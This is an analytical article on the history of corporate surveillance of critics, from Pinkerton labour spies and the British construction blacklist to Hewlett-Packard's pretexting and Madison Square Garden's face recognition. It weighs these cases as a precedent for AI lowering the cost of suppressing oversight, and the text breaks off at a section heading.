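# Corporate surveillance of critics as a precedent for AI-enabled suppression of oversight

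## What corporate surveillance of critics is

Corporate surveillance of critics is the gathering of information, by a company or on its behalf, about people and groups who try to expose, change or restrain what the company does. In the United States it goes back to the private detective agencies of the nineteenth century. Allan Pinkerton founded one in 1850 and mostly pursued criminals. After he died in 1884, his sons took over the firm and moved into anti-union and strike-breaking work, as Ruskin recounts in *Spooky Business* (2013), a survey of company spying on nonprofit groups. By the end of the twentieth century the targets included environmentalists, food-safety groups, animal-rights activists and whistleblowers, and the methods, some proven and some only alleged, ranged from searching rubbish bins to tapping telephones.

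This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because watching critics used to take many hours of skilled human work, and AI systems can now do much of it, including reading, sorting, matching names and writing messages. Some companies may also let AI systems decide how to pursue many of their goals, with few people reviewing each decision. It is unclear whether whatever restrained earlier companies would also restrain these.

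### The main terms

A *critic* is a person or group outside a company's control that tries to expose, change or restrain its conduct. The term covers unions, campaigners, journalists, litigants and whistleblowers, whether or not they are right or fair. Employees are critics when they act as union members or whistleblowers, because they do not answer to the company in that role.

*Oversight* is the ability of regulators, courts, the press, workers and the public to learn what a company does and to make it stop. Critics supply much of the information the others act on, so spying on a small campaign group can affect people who have never heard of it. The University of Bath policy brief *Corporate and police spying on activists undermines democracy* argues that democratic deliberation needs civil society to take part, so sabotaging campaigners casts doubt on the terms on which officials make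 policy.

*Monitoring* means collecting information about critics from outside their groups, without breaking into their systems. Examples include reading their public posts and photographing their demonstrations. *Infiltration* means placing or recruiting someone inside a group who reports to the company while deceiving the group. *Discrediting* means using information, true or false, to make others distrust or abandon a critic.

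Collecting information on critics is hard to separate from acting on it. In *Activist Intelligence and Covert Corporate Strategy*, a doctoral thesis by a researcher who had earlier worked with Dutch activist groups, Lubbers (2009) argues that companies spy on critics to prepare a response, and that studies of spying should therefore include what the company does next. For example, when the Clean Clothes Campaign began a protest over child labour at the clothing chain C&A in 1990, the company almost at once produced printed answer sheets and a booklet on its policies. Until then, C&A had been a closed family firm that did not even publish annual reports. A volunteer who had joined the campaign as it planned the protest was collecting its papers for a security consultancy, and Lubbers concludes that this inside information made the quick reply possible. This inference from the timing is plausible,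 and the case shows that a company can weaken a campaign without smearing anybody.

A *check* is anything that makes surveillance of critics rarer, smaller in scale or riskier for the company. Examples include detectives' hourly fees, criminal statutes, former employees who talk about the surveillance, and newspapers willing to print their accounts.

### Where the line runs

Companies also spy on each other. Ruskin's definition of corporate espionage covers spying on both rivals and activists, but only by unethical or illegal methods. Surveillance of critics excludes spying on rivals, whose losses are mainly commercial, and includes lawful monitoring, because a legal file on protesters may still frighten them or help the company outmanoeuvre them. Rivals and critics also have different kinds of information worth stealing. Ruskin proposes a new US law against the theft of "noneconomic" information,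 such as a campaign's strategy memos, which have no market price.

Ordinary supervision of staff is harder to separate from surveillance, because a manager who walks the floor will see union activity without looking for it. In *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))*, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right to organise, defines spying as "doing something out of the ordinary to observe the activity". Under that definition, a supervisor who notices open union activity in a place supervisors often visit is not spying, but a security officer who follows a union steward into the cafeteria is. ASIS International's *Watch the Workplace Legally* (2015), an article for security professionals, describes such a case, in which management had assigned officers to follow employees and the board found that the surveillance was not ordinary business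 activity.

The people who carry out the surveillance often know its purpose. In a dispute at a US care facility that reached the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, one manager testified that the extra managers on the wards were instructed to watch whether employees gathered in groups. The manager raised concerns and was told that the employer was "trying to figure out who was for the Union and who wasn't."

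Photographs have caused more disagreement. The NLRB's guidance says employers may not photograph peaceful union activity. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to treat every such photograph as a violation and instead asked whether the conduct, in its circumstances, might reasonably tend to coerce or intimidate employees. These rules were written to protect employees under one American statute, not campaigners or journalists. Still, they suggest two questions for any case of surveillance: whether the company went out of its way to look, and whether a reasonable person would feel intimidated.

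The hardest cases involve protection against violence. Suppose a company's security team learns of a message that makes a credible threat against an executive and gives a home address and a date. The team identifies the sender, finds out whether they are nearby, tells the police, and closes the file once the danger has passed. This is protection, even if the sender is a well-known critic of the company. The team chose its subject because of a threat, collects information relevant to that threat, and has a point at which to stop.

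Now suppose the same team photographs a lawful protest outside headquarters, identifies the people in the photographs and keeps a file on everyone who came. This is monitoring of critics, because attendance is the only reason for the file and nothing would lead the team to close it. The team's best defence is that it cannot tell who is dangerous without first looking at the crowd, and the person who wrote the threat may well be there. That is a fair reason to look at the crowd but a poor one for keeping records on people the team has cleared.

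Real cases mix the two. In the 1990s Group 4, then Britain's largest security firm, worked at the site of the Newbury bypass, where opponents of the road had occupied woodland in its path. The site had a real security problem. Nearly a third of the road's £74 million cost went on security, and one confrontation in January 1997 ended in arson. Group 4 said it had bought information about where and when protesters would be present because their activities might affect its customers' people or property. But Lubbers, citing tape recordings that the *Sunday Times* had heard, reports that the firm's supplier also passed on protesters' addresses, car registrations, National Insurance numbers and details of their unemployment benefit. Knowing the time and place of a blockade helps guards protect a site, but benefit records have no obvious use for that purpose.

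### The chain from client to target

A company that wants more information than public sources offer can use its own security staff or hire outsiders. When it hires outsiders, the work tends to pass along a chain. The *client* is the company that benefits. The *intermediary* is a firm between the client and the spying, such as a law firm, a lobbying firm or a private investigator; Ruskin adds public relations and crisis-management firms. The *operative* is the person who does the spying, and the *target* is the critic.

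The best-documented American example involves Dow Chemical and Greenpeace, although much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Greenpeace, the target. Greenpeace was campaigning against the industrial use of chlorine, and Dow was the world's largest chlorine producer. Dow hired the public relations firm Ketchum, for roughly $500,000 a year according to a Greenpeace campaigner. Ketchum worked with Beckett Brown International (BBI), a security firm that employed former Secret Service and CIA officers. BBI hired subcontractors, including a serving Washington police officer. Greenpeace alleged in its complaint that its rubbish was collected more than 120 times between July 1998 and July 2000, and that the police officer was present at least 55 of those times. A federal judge dismissed the racketeering suit in 2011, ruling that the link between Greenpeace's injuries and the alleged scheme was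 too remote. In 2013 a local court let parts of a second suit go ahead.

| Client | Intermediary | Operative | Target | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Chemical | Ketchum, then BBI | BBI staff and subcontractors | Greenpeace | Allegations in Greenpeace's lawsuit, with BBI documents (Ruskin) |
| Shell and BP | Hakluyt, a firm founded by former British intelligence officers | A freelance spy posing as a filmmaker | Greenpeace and other campaigners | Hakluyt admitted employing the spy; both oil companies acknowledged hiring Hakluyt (Lubbers) |
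| Électricité de France (EDF) | Kargus Consultants | A computer specialist | Greenpeace | Under criminal investigation in 2009; EDF denied paying for hacking (Lubbers) |

Each firm in such a chain can reword the instructions it passes down and the information it passes back up. Hakluyt's co-founder described a system in which up to five associates worked separately on an assignment, and the directors in London then weighed the results and wrote the final report. A client who reads such a report can learn what a campaign is planning without learning how anyone found out.

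Subcontracting makes denial easy. The client's contract is with a respectable firm, the invoice may be for "research", and no one at the client needs to have asked for anything illegal. Ruskin calls this plausible deniability and counts it as an advantage of using intermediaries, along with the specialised talent that subcontracting brings. A client who hired an outside firm for its skills may not know what a subcontractor did. EDF's security director defended watching activist groups as "a duty to be vigilant" and said the company had no need to pay hackers. Outsiders cannot easily tell a client who was deceived from one who took care not to ask, because both will say the same thing.

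A current prosecution shows how long it can remain unclear who commissioned the surveillance of critics. The US Justice Department accuses Amit Forlit, an Israeli private investigator, of running a hacking operation against climate activists. The indictment alleges that a Washington lobbying firm working for a large Texas oil and gas company commissioned the operation, according to OPB's *Private eye accused of hacking American climate activists loses UK extradition fight* (2025). A filing by Forlit's own lawyer named the two as DCI Group and Exxon Mobil. Both say they were not involved, and US authorities had accused neither of wrongdoing, according to E&E News' *Court papers link Exxon to climate hacking ring for first time*. Forlit arrived in the United States for trial in April 2026, as Clark reported in *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial* (2026), ten years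 after one of the targeted campaigners had opened the first false emails.

### The argument from precedent

People who worry that AI will help companies to escape oversight can appeal to this history. Set out in steps, with the main objection to each, their argument runs:

1. Companies with much to lose have suppressed critics, by spying on them and using what they learned to weaken them. A sceptic will answer that the known cases show what some companies did and say little about what most would do.
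2. Specific checks, such as cost, law, leaks and public exposure, limited how far those companies went. It is hard to rule out, however, that many companies held back simply because they had no wish to spy, in which case the checks deserve less credit.
3. AI weakens some of those checks. Against this, AI is also available to critics, journalists and regulators, who can use it to detect surveillance and to search company records.
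4. So suppression of critics could grow. The conclusion fails if the checks that AI leaves standing are the ones that did most of the work.

The first premise requires only that companies under enough pressure have sometimes spied on their critics, not that spying is common. According to Ruskin, spying requires a company willing to use espionage and accept its risks, and a nonprofit that threatens the company's assets or image seriously enough. Most pairs of company and critic presumably don't meet both conditions. Sellers of spying services can also create demand for them. Mark Floegel of Greenpeace told Ruskin that public relations firms had approached companies his group was targeting and offered to save them from embarrassment.

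The second and third premises are causal claims, and the argument depends more on them. We can't know whether AI will remove a limit without knowing which limit actually held the company back in each case. If one company never infiltrated a group because infiltrators cost too much, and another because it feared prosecution, cheap software changes the calculation only for the first.

### What the known cases can and cannot show

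This account rests on cases that were exposed, mostly by luck. French police discovered the EDF affair while investigating a theft from the laboratory that had tested a Tour de France cyclist for doping. BBI's files reached a reporter through a former investor in the firm. The Dutch volunteer who collected the Clean Clothes Campaign's papers operated for more than seven years, and about 30 organisations knew him as their waste-paper collector before several campaigners compared notes. Lubbers says operations are hardly ever exposed while they are still running, and chose case studies partly by whether documents existed.

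Careless operations are more likely to be exposed, so the public record overrepresents them as well as understating the total. Suppose, for illustration, that companies ran 500 operations against critics, 100 of them careless and 400 careful. If one in five careless operations and one in a hundred careful ones come to light, the public learns of 20 careless operations and 4 careful ones. Careless operations then make up 83 per cent of known cases, though they are only 20 per cent of all operations. Nobody could estimate the total from the 24 known cases without the odds of exposure, which are unknown.

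The same bias tends to make readers overrate exposure as a check on spying, because every case on record is one in which exposure eventually worked. Readers may also underrate how often companies hold back, because those that considered spying and decided against it leave almost no trace.

Ruskin's survey is the most convenient collection of cases, but it has all of these weaknesses, most of which Ruskin admits. Its publisher, Essential Information, is an advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader (Nonprofit Quarterly, *Chicanery and Skullduggery in Corporate Spying against Nonprofits*, 2013). Private detectives working for General Motors followed Nader in the 1960s. The survey mainly covers the seventeen years before its publication in November 2013, draws heavily on press reports and court complaints, and ends with a list of proposed laws. It also counts "planned espionage", so some of the companies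 it names may never have spied on anyone.

Nader (2014) counts 27 sets of stories in the survey. The contents list matches that count if each group of targets is counted separately, but eight of the 27 concern BBI and three more concern another private intelligence firm, Stratfor. The survey therefore contains considerably fewer than 27 independent observations, and much of its detail comes from BBI papers that one investor decided to hand over.

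Ruskin calls the picture "fragmentary at best" and says of how common such spying is, "We don't really know." He thinks it is likely much more common than documented. Given how the known cases surfaced, some undercounting is almost certain, but the survey provides no way to estimate how much. The few available figures come from interested parties. Russell Corn, managing director of Diligence, claimed that private spies made up a quarter of every activist camp. Ruskin quotes the figure but warns that it may be self-serving, since Diligence sold corporate intelligence.

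## Monitoring critics from outside

A company that monitors its critics chooses whom to watch, gathers records about them, combines the records into a file, shares the file with people who can use it, and then acts on it.

A document from Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, shows the first four steps on a small scale. On 22 December 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the Garden was using face recognition to keep out its owner's enemies. The next day someone at the company compiled a file called "Facial Recognition Activists.docx". Hackers published it with other stolen data in June 2026, and *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* (Cox, 2026) described its contents. The file covered three campaigners whom the press had quoted against the technology. It listed each one's background, contact details where available, social media accounts,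 follower counts and past remarks. One screenshot showed a tweet, then 16 hours old, in which the campaigner Evan Greer asked which members of the New York City Council might introduce a ban. The file was in a shared company folder called "Activists", where other staff could apparently open it. Cox could not establish who wrote it, and the Garden did not respond to a request for comment.

Most of the material in the file was already public. Merging it made months of remarks readily available to anyone deciding whether to let Greer into a concert, who would not normally have searched for them. It is unclear whether anyone at the Garden ever used the file to make such a decision. How much a company can hurt someone with a file depends on what the company controls, such as entry to an arena or access to work.

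### The construction blacklist

British construction companies refused people work in this way for decades. After a national strike in the early 1970s, some of them formed a "Services Group" inside the Economic League, a body founded in 1919 to combat what its members saw as subversion. The League disbanded in 1993 after press attention and a parliamentary inquiry, but the construction companies still found their part of it useful. According to *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), an interim report by MPs on the Scottish Affairs Committee, they set up a new organisation, the Consulting Association, and put Ian Kerr, who had worked for the League since 1969, in charge. The builder Sir Robert McAlpine lent the association £10,000 to buy the League's construction files, which therefore stayed in use. Some members disliked the purchase because the files contained political references they did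 not want to be associated with. Kerr persuaded them that no other database was available and said he would edit this one.

The member companies supplied most of the new information, which came from their own sites. Kerr added material from *Socialist Worker*, anarchist magazines and other publications he found in London's radical bookshops. Some information also came from inside the unions. Several cards, for example, record that the electricians' union objected to a worker.

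A company that was hiring faxed Kerr a list of applicants. He compared the list with his card index and telephoned the company's personnel department. He said "All clear" if he had no card for anyone, but if he had one, he said all clear except for that name and ended the call. He then rang the company's main contact, someone at about the level of a human resources director, and passed on what was on the card without comment. The personnel clerks never learned what was on it. Kerr's office destroyed each day's lists in the evening.

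Members paid an annual fee, at first £3,500, plus between £1.00 and £2.20 for each name they checked. Kerr gave the example of a company hiring 20 workers from 50 applicants, which could check all 50 for at most £110. At that price, companies could afford to check people they had no particular reason to suspect. Skanska, one of the heaviest users, estimated from incomplete invoices that it had made around 66,000 checks. It fairly pointed out that more than 90,000 people had worked on its sites in 2008 alone. The committee concluded that members ran these checks routinely.

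The cards mixed fact, opinion and guesswork. The committee's chairman, Ian Davidson, had time to read roughly 20 per cent of them and selected the extracts he published, so the extracts are not a random sample. Some entries concern violence or alleged dishonesty, but many concern ordinary union work or complaints about safety. One worker "drew H&S issues to the attention of site manager", and another "showed signs of militancy over safety". Kerr's informants also had trouble telling people apart. One card recorded a guess that two men might be twins, and another that a man might be somebody's son.

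A good work record did not reliably clear a worker's name. The Scottish Affairs Committee reproduced a 2005 entry in which a project manager questioned why a company had turned a man down, and described him as punctual, hard-working and one of the best workers on the site. The company decided to "note and monitor". Another card appears to describe a man who was drawn into a dispute on London's Jubilee Line extension in the late 1990s but was "not in front line of action". It records that seven companies did not employ him between 2001 and 2008.

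Kerr said this was not a blacklist, because a card did not automatically bar anyone and the companies made their own decisions. One extract supports his account: "Rough and hard but handleable. Co has employed." The committee called the argument "evasive wordplay", and Kerr agreed that companies used the service to weed out certain people. McAlpine said it had never operated a blacklist. The companies did have a commercial reason to avoid disputes, which could delay a project and trigger penalty clauses. But a safety representative who stops work on a dangerous scaffold can cause the same delay as someone who stops it for no reason, and the cards did little to distinguish between them.

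#### The raid and what followed

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, learned of the association from a *Guardian* article in June 2008. It traced Kerr to an office in Droitwich, obtained a warrant and searched the office in February 2009. The index it seized held details on 3,213 workers, according to 4NI's *ICO Seizes Covert Database Of Construction Industry Workers* (2009). The lead investigator estimated that his team took only 5 to 10 per cent of the papers there, because the warrant covered only a blacklist of construction workers. Kerr later confirmed that the rest had included files on environmental activists. Those files were destroyed, so nobody can establish how far the association's interests extended beyond construction.

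A court fined Kerr £5,000 for running the database without registering it. This was the only sanction available under the data protection law of the time, according to Out-Law's *Builders' blacklist compiler fined £5,000 under DPA*. McAlpine paid the fine for him. Construction companies had paid Kerr's firm £478,937 in the three years before the raid, according to Building's *Information Commissioner to serve Enforcement Notices*, so the fine was about 1 per cent of that income. It equalled £1.56 for each worker in the index, less than the top price of a single check. The ICO ordered 14 companies to stop using the database but took no further action against them.

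Most of the people on the cards did not know about them. The ICO publicised the seizure and waited for workers to come forward. About 2,400 telephoned, and the ICO matched 198 of them to a card. It began tracing the other people on the cards, through their National Insurance numbers, only after it was criticised, and it was still writing to them in late 2013, according to an ICO (2013) letter and factsheet. Workers who knew they were listed could still lose a legal claim. Carillion accepted that an engineer named Dave Smith had been on the blacklist, but his claim against it failed because a subcontractor, not Carillion, had employed him.

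A group of the companies opened a compensation scheme in 2013, and in 2016 they settled with three unions for a package that the ICO's *Construction employment deny list* describes as "worth millions of pounds". The ICO said in 2013 that its investigation had found no evidence of other blacklists, but this is limited reassurance because the investigators left a lot of paper in the office. The MPs thought most of the companies sincerely regretted being caught, but were not convinced that they would have stopped if they had not been caught.

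### Hewlett-Packard's phone records

The construction companies could fill most of their cards from what their own managers saw, but Hewlett-Packard, the American computer maker, wanted records that belonged to other people. Information known only to its board had reached the press, and in 2005 and 2006 the company began two investigations to find the source. The search was legitimate in itself, because a board has good reason to keep its discussions private.

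According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Lessons Learned* (2006), Hewlett-Packard's investigation team brought in Ron DeLia, who ran an outside security firm and allegedly encouraged the team to use "pretexting". Here, that meant calling a telephone company, pretending to be a customer and asking for that customer's records. Such records show who called whom and when, but not what they said. An investigator can still use them to find a source, because a director whose number appears among a reporter's calls shortly before a story becomes a suspect. The search also covers everyone else the reporter called.

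Out-Law reported that Hewlett-Packard had gathered information on the private calls and movements of directors, their families and nine journalists. The journalists and relatives owed the company no duty of confidence.

Hewlett-Packard conceded in a securities filing that its investigators had used pretexting, according to *HP obtained reporters' phone records to find sources* (2006), published by the press freedom group RCFP. The chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, and two other directors resigned. On 28 September 2006 Dunn told a congressional subcommittee that she had believed phone records were publicly available. *Scandal at Hewlett Packard From Silicon Valley's Parent to Big Brother* (Lochhead, 2006) reported that the company's former general counsel, ethics chief and head of global security all refused to testify. A board would expect its general counsel and ethics chief to stop an operation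 like this one, though their refusal to testify does not prove guilt. The telephone company Verizon sued 20 data brokers for obtaining the records by fraud. California's attorney general investigated, and the US securities regulator also took action, which Ferrera and Howard (2008), in *Airing a Board's Dirty Laundry*, thought could affect corporate governance more than the rest of the affair.

It probably mattered that the directors and technology reporters could turn to lawyers, newspapers and members of Congress, while most of the electricians on Kerr's cards did not know they had anything to complain about.

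### Face recognition at Madison Square Garden

Kerr's system matched people by name and National Insurance number, and the cards record that some workers changed one or the other to get a job. That would not work against face recognition, which doesn't need a name or a document. The software converts each face a camera captures into a set of measurements, compares them with those of people on a stored list, and alerts a guard when two sets are close enough.

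Madison Square Garden has used facial recognition since 2018. In the summer of 2022, its parent company adopted a policy of excluding every lawyer at any firm that represented its opponents in court. New York's attorney general said the policy affected about 90 firms and thousands of lawyers. No guard could memorise so many faces, so the policy would have been almost impossible to enforce without software.

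In late November 2022, Kelly Conlon took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall, which the same company owns. Conlon's firm was suing one of the company's restaurants. Guards identified her by name and employer, showed her that she was on the exclusion list, and turned her away. She waited outside in the rain while the troop watched the show, according to NYSBA (2023), a report by a working group of the New York State Bar Association.

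The company's stated reason was that opposing lawyers might use a visit to question its employees or collect evidence outside the court's rules. This is a real concern in litigation, but it doesn't explain the policy well. Under the policy, the company could keep Conlon out whether or not she had any part in the case, and could refuse to sell a banned lawyer tickets even for somebody else. The company also defended the technology, telling Fortune (2023) that the system kept images only of people it had already told to stay away or whose past misconduct made them a security risk. That answers a worry about ordinary visitors but not about the lawyers, whom the company had already told to stay away.

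Unlike Kerr's clients, the Garden was open about what it was doing, and had written to Conlon's firm twice before the show. This gave the lawyers something to sue over, but it also warned them that they would be banned if they took a case against the Garden. The bar association's working group feared that a lawyer with season tickets to the New York Knicks, the basketball team that plays there, might decline such a case. It asked readers to imagine an airline or a hospital system doing the same. A ban from the only hospital in town would be much harder to ignore than a ban from Knicks games. The group represents lawyers, however, and was making a prediction.

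So far the lawyers and regulators have won little. In March 2023 a state appeals court, the Appellate Division, First Department, held in *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* (2023) that the company must admit ticket holders to concerts and plays, because an old civil rights statute lists theatres and concert halls. The statute does not list sports arenas, so the company could still turn lawyers away from a Knicks game in the same building. The court also struck down an injunction because the statute provides only for money. In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed a separate suit by two other people. The judge reasoned that New York City's biometrics law forbids selling face data, not using it, according to Constangy's *Fan challenges use of facial recognition at New York Mets' Citi Field*.

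The state's liquor regulator had a stronger threat, because an arena without a liquor licence loses a good deal of money. It charged the company with breaking a rule that licensed premises must be open to the public, but dropped the charges in a settlement in July 2026. Three venues paid $10,000 each over an unrelated corporate change that the company had made without authorisation (Kost, 2026, *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*). The regulator said it was reviewing its rules and that the deal did not endorse the exclusion policy. The company said the penalties had nothing to do with its "biometric practices".

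By then the June leak had revived the subject. Besides the file on activists, the magazine *Wired* reported on an internal database with nearly 40,000 entries on prominent people in sport, politics and entertainment. The company sued *Wired*, saying the database was for customer relations and had nothing to do with surveillance. *Wired* stood by its reporting.

A bill now proposes the ban that Greer asked for in 2022. It would stop businesses open to the public from using face recognition and similar technology to identify customers, and would let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach. Lane (2026) reports in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that in August 2026 the mayor's administration and 28 of the 51 council members supported the bill, but the council's speaker had not endorsed it. A spokesperson for the Garden replied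 that people have always recognised each other's faces and now do it electronically. On 13 November the campaign group S.T.O.P., whose founder was one of the three people in the Garden's file, was still calling on the council to pass a ban.

### Intelligence on opponents of AI

Madison Square Garden monitored its opponents itself, but other companies can hire outside firms to do this. In August 2026, Boguslaw described three such firms in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine. They offer intelligence on opposition to AI and to the data centers that run it. Hundreds of local groups in the United States now oppose these centers over issues such as electricity prices, water and land use, and the firms treat this opposition as a business risk.

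In March 2025, the corporate intelligence company RANE Network emailed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity and gas transmission in the US, to offer a tailored report on "anti-technology sector sentiment". The report would cover the causes of the hostility, the role of misinformation, risks to supply chains, and how technology companies could respond. In May 2026, RANE held an hour-long webinar in which its analysts discussed the sources of the backlash, including artists, labour unions, environmentalists and laid-off employees, and watching "online chatter". RANE owns Stratfor, whose leaked emails had shown it monitoring critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola.

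In an article on its website in June, Kroll, a much larger investigations firm, offered data center operators "risk intelligence" on subjects that included activism, labour tensions and public controversy. Liferaft, which monitors online posts and belongs to the security company Securitas, published a report on 31 July called "Threats to AI Infrastructure and Executives". Its staff had analysed thousands of posts over several months, and they warned of a shift from "personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric".

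Boguslaw documents well what the firms offered but gives little evidence of what happened next. The article does not show that the energy regulator bought RANE's report, and it names no AI company or data center operator as a customer. It refers to dossiers about critics, but the products it describes cover moods, movements and topics, and it identifies no person on whom any of the three firms kept a file. It does not accuse them of infiltration or hacking. In July hundreds of people protested outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Boguslaw infers from the three firms' marketing that the protest fits all their criteria for surveillance, but does not report that any of them watched it.

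Of the five steps, the article documents gathering, along with a willingness to sell the results. Compiling files on individuals would take little extra work, since the posts come from accounts, many of which carry a name. How little it would now cost depends on the price of automated profiling.

### The security case

Companies have grounds to monitor critics even if most are not dangerous, because one attacker is enough to kill an executive or set fire to a building, and people who plan violence sometimes announce it in public. A company that ignored such a post would struggle to explain why to its staff after an attack. RANE's analysts told their audience that some anti-technology and environmental groups had gone beyond protest to violent extremism. If so, a security team has reason to learn how those groups operate before one of them targets the company.

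Dangerous people are hard to pick out because angry people far outnumber them. Suppose 10,000 people post angrily about an AI company and ten of them are dangerous. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the others will list about 209 names, 200 of them harmless. A security team may accept that many false matches to find the nine, but it would then have to check all 209 names and delete most of them. Boguslaw quotes nothing from the three firms about deletion.

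Liferaft's report described coordinated rhetoric as a warning sign that deserves attention "because it tracks with how movements organize". Violent movements do organise this way, but so do residents' groups opposing planning applications. Someone who goes from complaining alone to organising a meeting becomes a more effective critic but no more likely to hurt anyone, so software that scores coordination as a threat would rank the most effective campaigners highest.

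Much of what the firms offer also has little to do with safety. RANE's topics included "increasing regulatory scrutiny", and Kroll's included "reputational events". A site's guards would probably have little use for assessments of either, but they are useful to a company's lobbying and public relations staff. A client that buys the whole package for its security team can, technically, share it with those staff.

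The files may also reach the government. Boguslaw cites reporting by *Wired* that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had begun using a category called "anti-tech extremism" and had applied it to constitutionally protected speech and assembly. Police need to hear about real threats, and companies are often the first to see them. But a harmless person on a list of 209 is worse off if the list goes to the FBI than if it stays with a company's guards, and has no obvious way to find out that the company shared it.

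## Placing spies inside unions and campaign groups

A company that wants to know what campaigners decide in a closed meeting needs an infiltrator, someone who attends and secretly reports back. It cannot learn this by using software to scan public posts.

A spy inside a group hears about a strike or protest while members are still arguing over whether to hold it, which gives the company time to prepare. A spy who becomes the group's secretary also gets the membership list, including the names of people who have never said anything in public. Spies can also influence the group by voting, arguing for plans that will fail, and urging other members to break the law. If members learn there is a spy but not who it is, they may stop trusting each other, which can harm a small group more than the spy's reports do.

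### The La Follette Committee

The La Follette Committee, a US Senate subcommittee led by Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin, carried out the most detailed official investigation of infiltration. It examined employers' interference with unions from 1936 to 1941, and could use subpoenas to compel people to testify or hand over documents. Spies, the detectives who ran them and the companies that paid for them all testified, whereas much of what the public knows about later corporate spying comes from leaks and lawsuits.

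Even so, the committee did not get every record, because most of the agencies it subpoenaed, including Pinkerton, tried to destroy theirs first. The committee's staff recovered some of the paper. Janiewski's *From Labor Rights to the Right to Work* (2022) cites a September 1936 *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "Senate Agents Piece Scraps of Seized Letters". An employers' group, the Industrial Association of San Francisco, also destroyed records. The committee's report, extracted in Who Built America?'s *Congress Investigates the 1934 San Francisco Strike*, says this "flagrant destruction" kept the committee from fully documenting the group's activities.

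The committee's counts are therefore probably too low. It found 3,871 labour spies at work between 1933 and 1937. Pinkerton alone had 1,228 operatives, of whom 55 were in the United Auto Workers, 17 in the textile workers' union, nine in the rubber workers' and five in the mine workers'. Pinkerton also gave the committee a list of its employees who belonged to unions. According to The Spectator (1937), a British weekly whose correspondent plainly sided with the unions, the list named 132 people. More than a third of them, 47, held union office, including six presidents, five vice-presidents and nine recording secretaries. The agencies particularly wanted their people to become secretaries, because a secretary could easily see every member's name.

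#### How the service worked

More than 200 agencies sold what they called "industrial service". Typically, an agency got a detective a job in the client's factory, where he made friends with the other workers and wrote a report every day. If the factory had a union, he joined it and reported on its meetings. The employer then dismissed the active members, either immediately or after they ignored a warning to stop. The committee concluded that an employer using such a system could know as much about a union's plans "as though he himself were running the union".

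General Motors officials testified that their plants had paid $994,856 to all the agencies they used between January 1934 and July 1936, including $419,850 to Pinkerton. The total averages about $385,000 a year. The investigation also gave a lower figure of $839,764 for the company's spending on labour detectives, perhaps because it leaves out some of the agencies' other services.

A much larger figure from the hearings, $80 million a year for all American employers, is harder to believe. More than 200 companies would have had to spend as much as General Motors, one of the largest employers in the country, to reach that total. It also comes to over $20,000 a year for each of the 3,871 spies, when one agency offered a union official $150 a month to spy. Agencies kept part of the fees, and there were certainly spies the committee never found, but these would have to explain a very large gap.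 The General Motors figures are better evidence because they come from the company that paid the bills.

#### What the spies did to unions

A union of typewriter workers in Hartford, Connecticut, had 2,500 paying members when a man whom *The Spectator* calls Mr. X arrived in 1934. He later became its secretary. Less than a year after he arrived, the union had 75 paying members, and at most about ten came to meetings. In November 1935 the American Federation of Labor, the national body to which the union belonged, sent its branches a questionnaire about spying. Mr. X filled it in for Hartford and answered "no knowledge" to more than half the questions. A week after his reply arrived, the union's newspaper printed his photograph and exposed him as a detective agency's employee.

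The union at Flint, Michigan, where General Motors had several plants, shrank even more, from 26,000 members to 122 in about a year. The Spectator calls this the direct result of spying by paid union officials. Spies probably contributed, since members lost their jobs after their names reached the company. But workers also leave unions that have lost a dispute or failed to win anything, and the membership figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Infiltration also seems to have had limits, since the United Auto Workers later organised General Motors despite having 55 Pinkerton operatives in the union.

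Companies also spied on officials who were trying to settle labor disputes. During a strike at a General Motors plant in Toledo in 1935, the federal government sent Edward McGrady, the assistant secretary of labor, to negotiate. Pinkerton detectives working for General Motors followed him, and two of them took the hotel room next to his to listen to his conversations. This is one of the few known cases of a company spying on a government official while he was dealing with it.

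#### Unreliable spies

Companies could not easily check the reports they were buying. In a second article, The Spectator (1937) reported testimony that agencies edited spies' reports before clients saw them. One spy's superiors told him his reports needed "more meat". Another detective said that when a client complained about getting too little information, he told his spies to use their imagination. A worker could presumably lose his job over something a spy had made up to satisfy a client.

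Agencies also created the trouble they offered to stop. One approached Carl Holderman, a district manager of the hosiery workers' union, and offered him $150 a month to spy. It also told him to start demanding higher wages and shorter hours at the Gotham Hosiery Company, which had about 1,200 workers at two mills. Meanwhile, the agency was telling Gotham's managers that trouble was coming and that it could solve the problem. Holderman reported the approach to his union, so the scheme failed. Unions ordinarily make such demands, so the agency's role would have been very hard for either side to spot.

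The agencies did not trust their own people either. A Burns agency operative told the committee that he had known the agency's men to check on colleagues, and that one might have been checking on him at the union meeting he had reported on. General Motors also asked Pinkerton to spy on Chrysler's spies.

#### The companies' defence

Employers told the committee they needed to know what was happening in their own businesses. Herman Weckler, general manager of the car maker De Soto, called spying "one method of getting information". The agencies said they protected clients from theft, sabotage and radicals. Robert Pinkerton, a descendant of the Pinkerton agency's founder, gave the committee a file on more than 2,000 convictions for crimes connected with labour disputes, including bombings and murders. He refused to reveal his sources, saying this would endanger his operatives.

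Some of these fears had a basis. In the 1870s a Pinkerton detective, James McParland, spent two and a half years among the Molly Maguires, a secret society in the Pennsylvania coalfields, and his evidence helped to convict twenty men of violent crimes. The University of Washington, which holds spies' reports from Seattle after the First World War, describes their background as "genuine labor radicalism and popular hysteria". An employer with good reason to expect a bombing could defend sending someone to find the bomber. It is much harder to see how the threat of a bombing would justify a daily report on who had joined the typewriter workers' union, or listening to a government mediator through a hotel wall.

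#### What Pinkerton and Congress did next

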